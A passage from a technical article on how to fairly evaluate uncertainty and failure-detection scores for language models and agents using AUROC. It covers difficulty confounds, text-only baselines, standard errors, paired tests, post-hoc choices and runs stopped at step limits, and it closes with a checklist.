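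In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) found such reversals on UNO-Bench, which has 3,730 questions about sound, images or both. Its four subsets differ in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from roughly 40% on open questions that combine sound and images to over 80% on questions about images alone.

| Score | Model that answered | Pooled AUROC | Average over subsets |
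|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | **0.637** | 0.602 |
| Grounding | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.612 | **0.610** |
| Self-Probing | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | **0.698** | 0.656 |
| Combined reasoning score | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.650 | **0.660** |

Semantic Volume measures how widely six sampled answers differ, and grounding measures how closely the reasoning matches the images and sound. Self-Probing prompts the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Models tend to state higher confidence on the easier subsets, which raises pooled AUROC without showing that they can detect their errors.

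Averaged over subsets, the scores that Ghinassi and colleagues propose lead by only 0.008 and 0.004, which is too little to show that they are better. The drop from the pooled leads of 0.024 and 0.048 shows that those leads came mostly from differences between the subsets. Averaging over subsets does not remove all effects of difficulty, because questions within a subset also differ in difficulty and the study scored only one final answer to each.

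### Baselines that use only the text

The way a benchmark presents its answers can also produce a high AUROC. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods for detecting false or unsupported answers across twelve models and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, and the model doesn't write its own. A detector can then succeed by comparing the two texts, regardless of what the model knows.

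Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the wording of the false and correct answers, giving rare words more weight. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. DRIFT, their own detector based on internal activations, reached 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model had to write its own answers to the same questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

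Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any result within 0.05 of the text baseline as a likely artefact. This is a useful warning, but a near match doesn't prove that a detector uses the same information as the baseline, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and still make different mistakes. Beating the baseline doesn't rule out an artefact either. One method scored 1.00 on MedHallu, 0.29 above the baseline, yet they attribute its score to the answers in the prompt. Rerunning the test without the artefact, as they did for DRIFT, gives much stronger evidence.

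Detectors kept some of their ability on HaluBench, where the prompts don't contain answers. DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.915, and SAPLMA, a simpler detector from 2023, reached 0.911. It is unclear how far they beat the text baseline, because *PARALLAX* reports that baseline as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another.

Agent runs rarely contain the correct answer, but they do have surface features such as length. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on τ²-bench, counting turns did almost as well as measuring agreement between repeated runs. A study that doesn't compare its new score with a turn count therefore doesn't show whether the score adds anything.

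### When difficulty is the useful part

A score that only tracks task difficulty can still be useful to an operator. At an airline, for example, each customer brings a different request, and the agent usually gets one attempt. If the score identifies the requests that the agent can't handle, the operator can send them to a person, even if the score is useless for comparing two attempts at the same request. Pooled AUROC is then the relevant measure, provided that the test has the same mix of easy and hard requests as the real work.

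A score based only on difficulty has an AUROC of 0.90 when the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, but 0.60 when those rates are 70% and 50%. If an operator has already removed the requests the agent would almost certainly fail, the score would therefore separate successes from failures much less well than it did on the benchmark. If a request's category predicts failure equally well, the operator may also not need to run the agent to get the estimate.

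Difficulty can also guide how much computation to use. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of sampling answers for a majority vote. The first sampled 256 answers to every question. The second stopped as soon as 32 answers had high confidence over their first 1,000 tokens. This early score identified easy questions, which then needed fewer samples. The second method used 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Weighting each vote by confidence over the last 500 tokens then raised accuracy to 79.54%. This late score helped choose between answers to the same question, though for only four of the five models.

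A score based only on task difficulty can't help choose among attempts at the same task, because it is the same for all of them. Someone who runs an agent five times and wants to keep the best result needs a score that reflects which runs went better. A rule that restarts the agent whenever its confidence is low also needs such a score. If the score measured only difficulty, the rule would restart every attempt at a hard task, including the successful ones, until it reached its limit.

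### Testing agents within tasks

Few agent results so far can separate task difficulty from what happened in the run. Bouchard and Chauhan scored one main run per task, so their data contain no pairs of runs on the same task to compare. Li and colleagues had eight attempts at every question, which would allow that comparison, but their AUROC of 0.85 pools attempts across questions. Still, their separate results for easier and harder questions suggest that difficulty does not fully explain that figure.

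Some studies measure task difficulty by design. *GraphACM* (2026) measures how consistently an agent acts over repeated runs and counts a task as a success if at least half of ten runs succeed. Its average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for verbalized confidence, therefore measures how well consistency ranks tasks. This is evidence that consistency could help decide which tasks to hand over, but not that it can identify which runs of a task failed.

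Researchers can measure both by running each task several times and reporting the within-task AUROC beside the pooled one. Only tasks with both successes and failures contribute to the within-task AUROC, so a study should also report how many there were. The result also depends on the averaging method. For the logit gap, Zhou and colleagues got 0.615 when they weighted every question equally and 0.583 when they weighted every success-failure pair equally, because the second method gives more weight to questions with an even mix of outcomes, which have the most pairs.

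Scores from the middle of a run also need a control for step number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares confidence only between attempts at the same task and step. Otherwise, a successful run could rank higher merely because its score came from a later step, when the agent was nearly finished. The opposite can happen when failed runs last longer, as may be the case for Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld.

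If each task can be run only once, researchers can still fit a baseline on the task's category, text and known difficulty, then test whether adding the confidence score improves predictions on new tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) provides data for such baselines, including 415,470 agent outcomes on tasks from 17 benchmarks and estimates of task difficulty. The baseline needs to capture difficulty well, because otherwise a confidence score can improve predictions just by measuring difficulty better, even if it contains no information about the run.

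## When does a higher AUROC show that one method is better?

Comparing two AUROCs can mislead even with reliable labels and a control for task difficulty. Suppose two uncertainty estimators have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.70 on the same 50 runs. The first may be better, but the gap could also be due to luck, choices the researchers made after seeing the results, or the runs they left out.

### How much AUROC varies by chance

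Hanley and McNeil's standard error estimates how much AUROC would vary if researchers repeated a test with new runs. For an AUROC of $A$ from $m$ successes and $n$ failures, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random successes both rank above the same failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one success ranks above two random failures. The formula needs them because pairs that share a run are not independent. If a failure has an unusually high score, for example, it spoils many pairs at once. The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the score distributions, so the result is approximate.

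With an AUROC of 0.70 from 40 successes and 10 failures, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. This gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 1.89 + 0.78}{400}} = 0.085.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.17, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87. The precision depends mostly on the rarer outcome:

| Successes | Failures | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.17 |
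| 400 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.05 |

With only ten failures, adding 30 more improves the AUROC estimate more than adding 360 successes. AUROC is the share of successes that rank above a failure, averaged over all failures. More successes make each share more precise, but there are still only ten shares to average. This makes capable agents hard to study, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of 50 tasks fails only two or three times.

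Bouchard and Chauhan had this problem on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, where four of their five models had only 10 to 13 runs with the rarer outcome. Across all their tests, the typical 95% margin was 0.10 when the rarer outcome occurred at least 20 times and 0.17 when it occurred less often.

A small sample can show that a score is better than chance if the effect is large. gpt-oss-20b succeeded on only 10 of 200 function-calling tasks, but its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.833, with an interval from 0.749 to 0.906. Showing that one score is better than another usually takes more data, because the difference between two scores is usually smaller than the difference between a score and chance.

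### Testing the difference on the same runs

Researchers usually test several estimators on the same runs, so the AUROCs share some of their luck. If a test happens to include a few very deceptive failures, both estimators will probably do worse. The standard error of the difference between two AUROCs is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

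where $r$ is the correlation between their chance errors. Suppose both standard errors are 0.085. If the estimators were tested on separate runs, $r$ is zero and the gap has to exceed about 0.24 to be clear at the 95% level. If they share their runs and $r$ is 0.75, a gap of 0.12 is enough. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores this correlation and can miss a real difference.

DeLong's test, the standard method, estimates the correlation $r$ between the two AUROCs from the data. Under each estimator, it computes the share of successes that rank above each failure and the share of failures that rank below each success. If these shares rise and fall together for the two estimators, $r$ is high.

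A bootstrap does the same job by simulation. A program draws tasks at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, then computes both AUROCs on the drawn tasks and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bouchard and Chauhan used a paired bootstrap on the airline tasks to compare each model's best score based on agreement between runs with its best self-assessment score. Agreement had the higher AUROC for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B, where agreement scored 0.868 and self-assessment 0.430.

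When a test includes several runs of each task, the bootstrap should draw whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of single runs. Suppose an agent always solves 40 tasks and always fails ten others, with the same confidence every time. Ten runs of each task produce 400 successes and 100 failures, for which the formula gives a margin of 0.05. But the extra runs add no information about how well the score will work on other tasks, so the margin should still be 0.17, as it is with one run per task. Real agents vary between runs, so repeated runs add some information, but less than the same number of new tasks would.

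### An audit with five correct answers

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors of wrong answers on two small models compressed to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 trivia questions. Llama 3.2 3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5 3B got 5, so correct answers were the rarer outcome. The table shows AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
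|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between sampled answers | **0.836** (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | **0.892** (0.798–0.964) |

Of four detectors, semantic entropy ranked last for Llama and first for Qwen. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four detectors, two random rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

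The order of the detectors is especially unreliable for Qwen, which has only five correct answers. Each contributes a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle would lower AUROC by 0.10, while the best and worst detectors differ by only 0.036. The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the bootstrap can only resample the same five correct answers.

Mittal and Mittal also report that the simple word-overlap detector is statistically tied with the more complex ones. They decided before the test to call it a tie if word overlap's AUROC fell within the interval of at least one complex detector for at least half of the models. That criterion is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the intervals are wider. Researchers need a narrow interval for the difference in AUROC, close to zero, to show that two detectors are about equally good. A paired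 test might have shown that word overlap beats semantic entropy for Llama, where the gap was 0.145.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Reporting only the best of several versions of a method inflates its AUROC, especially in small samples. Suppose ten versions are no better than chance and their errors are independent. The best of them will have an average AUROC of about 0.66 with 40 successes and 10 failures, and about 0.55 with 400 successes and 100 failures.

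Choosing the aggregation rule after seeing the results can by itself raise a method's AUROC. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best single rule for token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.53. Picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the results raised the average to 0.62. Some of that gain may be real, since different agents may need different rules, but only a test on new tasks could show how much.

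Thresholds inside a method give researchers the same freedom. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods for detecting wrong answers. Several of them group sampled answers by meaning, which requires a threshold for how similar two answers must be to count as the same. One method, Gated, uses semantic entropy when the samples differ in meaning and a trained classifier when they all agree. On HotpotQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.472 to 0.640 over 15 settings of the similarity threshold and a training parameter. To avoid picking the threshold that looked best in the test, Pawar and colleagues chose it on separate questions that they left out of the evaluation.

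Testing many methods also produces false discoveries. For 12 of the methods, Pawar and colleagues tested on each of seven datasets whether the scores differed between right and wrong answers. Of these 84 tests, 37 had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four, so many of the methods clearly do score right and wrong answers differently. But on the smallest dataset, Long-Text QA, only one method had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.036. If 12 independent methods were all useless, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of them had a p-value below 0.05.

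These tests also can't show which method is best, because they only compare each method with chance. In four of the 37 cases, the method was significantly worse than chance. Pawar and colleagues call the tests exploratory and note that the leading method's interval overlapped a competitor's on every dataset. On a set of finance questions, for example, the best method's AUROC was 0.746 and the fourth best's was 0.735, with margins of about 0.08.

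### Averaging folds or pooling them

Researchers often use cross-validation to test methods that need training. They split the data into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been used for testing. They can then compute AUROC within each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds and compute a single AUROC.

Pawar and colleagues did both with five folds. For GPT-4.1 mini on Long-Text QA, which has 30 questions, this changed the winner:

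| Method | Average over folds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | **0.731** | 0.688 |
| CoCoA | 0.683 | **0.728** |

CoCoA combines the probability of an answer with its similarity to other samples. It needs no training, so its scores were the same in both columns, and its AUROC changed only because the two calculations compare different pairs of right and wrong answers. A fold of six questions, with three right and three wrong answers, has nine pairs, so five such folds have 45. Pooling the 30 questions gives $15 \times 15 = 225$ pairs. Averaging over folds discards four fifths of these, and reversing a single pair changes a fold's AUROC by 0.11.

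For a trained method like Gated, pooling scores across folds can lower the AUROC because each fold's classifier may use a different part of the scale. Suppose one classifier gives a right answer 0.6 and a wrong one 0.5, while another gives a right answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8. Each ranks its pair correctly, so the average AUROC is 1. The pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the right answer at 0.6 ranks below the wrong one at 0.8. An operator would use only one classifier, so they would not have this problem.

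Neither calculation shows which method is better here. The pooled intervals are 0.47 to 0.88 for Gated and 0.53 to 0.92 for CoCoA. On the six larger datasets, the same type of method came first with both calculations.

### Different models make different errors

AUROCs are harder to compare between models than between methods that score the same answers, because each model makes its own errors. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that each model's confidence score is therefore tested on a different problem, so AUROCs for detecting errors can't be directly compared between models.

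Suppose agent A fails 10 of 100 tasks in ways that are hard to spot, and its AUROC is 0.60. Agent B fails the same ten tasks, and its successes also rank above those failures 60% of the time. But it fails 30 more tasks, in which it has less confidence than in any of its successes. B's AUROC is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.60 + 30 \times 1}{40} = 0.90.$$

B has a much higher AUROC than A, but it fails four times as often and is no better at detecting the difficult failures. If an operator accepts all 100 of A's runs, ten will be failures. If the operator instead uses B and rejects its 30 obvious failures, the remaining 70 runs will still include ten failures.

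*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) had already made this objection and warned that AUROC encourages researchers to design less accurate models. It recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve instead, which depends on both the model's accuracy and how its answers are ranked. This measure suits an operator choosing between two complete systems, but it doesn't show whether the better system has a better confidence score or is just more accurate.

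*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) disputes that AUROC favors inaccurate models. Across 484 image classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. This is good evidence that AUROC has no general bias towards inaccurate models. But a correlation near zero over hundreds of models does not make AUROC comparable between any particular two, and comparing agents A and B by AUROC would still be misleading.

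Agents can differ in accuracy far more than A and B do. On the same 200 function-calling tasks, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 5% and Qwen3.5-9B on 65%. "True" or "False" self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.75 for both. This measures how well the score separates 10 successes from 190 failures for gpt-oss-20b, and 130 successes from 70 failures for Qwen3.5-9B. The equal AUROCs therefore don't show that the two models are equally good at judging their own work.

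Agentic UQ also changes which runs succeed, so a difference in AUROC may not come from the confidence scores alone. To compare only the scores, researchers can compute them all on the same fixed set of runs.

### Ambiguous questions

The choice of test questions can also change which method scores higher. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 factual questions that each have one correct answer, and an ambiguous version of each. Most of the ambiguous versions replaced a specific name with a vague expression, and people checked that no reading was clearly the most likely. A model passed an ambiguous question only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

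They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, first on the clear questions alone and then on the clear and ambiguous versions together. Adding the ambiguous questions lowered every method's average AUROC and 79 of the 80 individual AUROCs. The exception was the probability of GPT-4.1's whole answer, whose AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.729.

GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence had the largest drop. On clear questions, its AUROC of 0.921 was the highest of the 16 methods by a wide margin. With ambiguous questions included, it fell to 0.662 and ranked 13th. GPT-4.1 answered only 28 of the clear questions wrongly, but it never asked for clarification, so all 539 ambiguous questions counted as failures and made up 95% of the failures in the combined test. Because AUROC is an average over failures, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.65 for telling the ambiguous questions from correctly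 answered ones, so GPT-4.1's confidence was much worse at detecting ambiguity than at detecting ordinary errors.

The effect on the ranking varied by model. With Qwen2.5 14B, verbalized confidence fell only from 0.793 to 0.773 and became the best method, because the others fell further.

The prompt probably made the ambiguous questions harder, because it told the models to give only the answer, in one short sentence, which discourages them from asking what the user meant. An agent that is free to ask could succeed on many of the questions these models failed. For an operator, the relevant AUROC comes from a test with about the same share of ambiguous requests as real customers send.

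### Runs that hit the step limit

Agent benchmarks stop a run after a fixed number of steps, often before anyone can tell whether it would have succeeded. Statisticians call such a case censored. Raghu and colleagues found many in their test of Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, the simulated online shop:

| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Finished, outcome known | 163 |
| Stopped at the 30-step limit | 145 |
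| Excluded for malformed output | 192 |
| All runs | 500 |

Evaluating only finished runs would drop 145 of the 308 usable runs. The dropped runs lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for the finished ones, and probably involved harder tasks. Yet the agent's average stated confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups.

Researchers could instead count the stopped runs as failures, but this can reverse a comparison. Suppose 100 runs succeed, 60 fail and 140 hit the limit, and stated confidence is about the same in stopped and finished runs, as it is on WebShop. Suppose also that a second score only counts steps, with fewer steps meaning higher confidence, and that step count does not predict success among finished runs.

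| Score | Finished runs only | Stopped runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | **0.70** | 0.61 |
| Number of steps | 0.50 | **0.85** |

The step count has the higher AUROC in the second comparison because every stopped run is longer than every success. But an operator can already see that a run hit the limit, so this advantage is little use once the run is over. Stated confidence does worse in this comparison because it barely distinguishes the stopped runs from the successes.

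Whether the stopped runs are failures depends on how the operator will use the agent. τ²-bench automatically gives 0 to a run that reaches its step limit, which is correct by definition if the operator will impose the same limit. If the agent will be allowed more steps, giving these runs 0 amounts to assuming that none of them would have succeeded. High confidence in a run that was one step from success would then lower a method's AUROC, even though the confidence was justified.

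Raghu and colleagues made this pessimistic assumption, counting stopped runs as failures, when they applied the Trajectory Proper Score, which judges the stated probability at every step. The recalibrated confidence scored −0.816 on finished runs alone and −0.657 when the stopped runs were included (higher is better), although the forecasts were the same. The recalibrated probabilities averaged below 50%, and low probabilities score well when every added run counts as a failure. One forecast based on token probabilities averaged above 50%, and the same change lowered its score by 2.07.

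They also describe a more exact approach, which estimates each stopped run's chance of success, for example by restarting the agent from that point, and then weights success and failure by their estimated probabilities. This works only if the reason for stopping doesn't depend on how the run is going. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless does not.

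Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 runs with malformed output for a similar reason, since a failing agent may be more likely to produce it. That is sensible for their method, but it removes 38% of all attempts, most of which an operator would probably regard as failures. Only a third of the original 500 runs finished.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Report the number of successes and failures beside every AUROC. In the trivia audit, one of five correct answers could have reversed the ranking.
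- Test the difference between two methods on the same runs, with DeLong's test or a paired bootstrap. Overlap between separate intervals is a poor substitute.
- If tasks have several runs, resample whole tasks. Otherwise, ten copies of the same result look like ten times the evidence.
- Choose aggregation rules and thresholds on separate tasks. Choosing the rule afterwards raised the average AUROC on τ²-bench from 0.53 to 0.62.
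- Report every method and version tested, and correct for their number. One "significant" result among 12 is weak evidence.
- Decide in advance whether to average folds or pool them, and check whether the winner changes, as it did on Long-Text QA.
- Compare confidence scores on one agent's runs. To compare whole systems, use their failure rates at the same coverage, since a worse agent can have a higher AUROC.
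- Report results with and without ambiguous requests. They moved GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence from first place to 13th.
- Account for every run that hit a limit or was excluded, and show the result with stopped runs left out and with them counted as failures.
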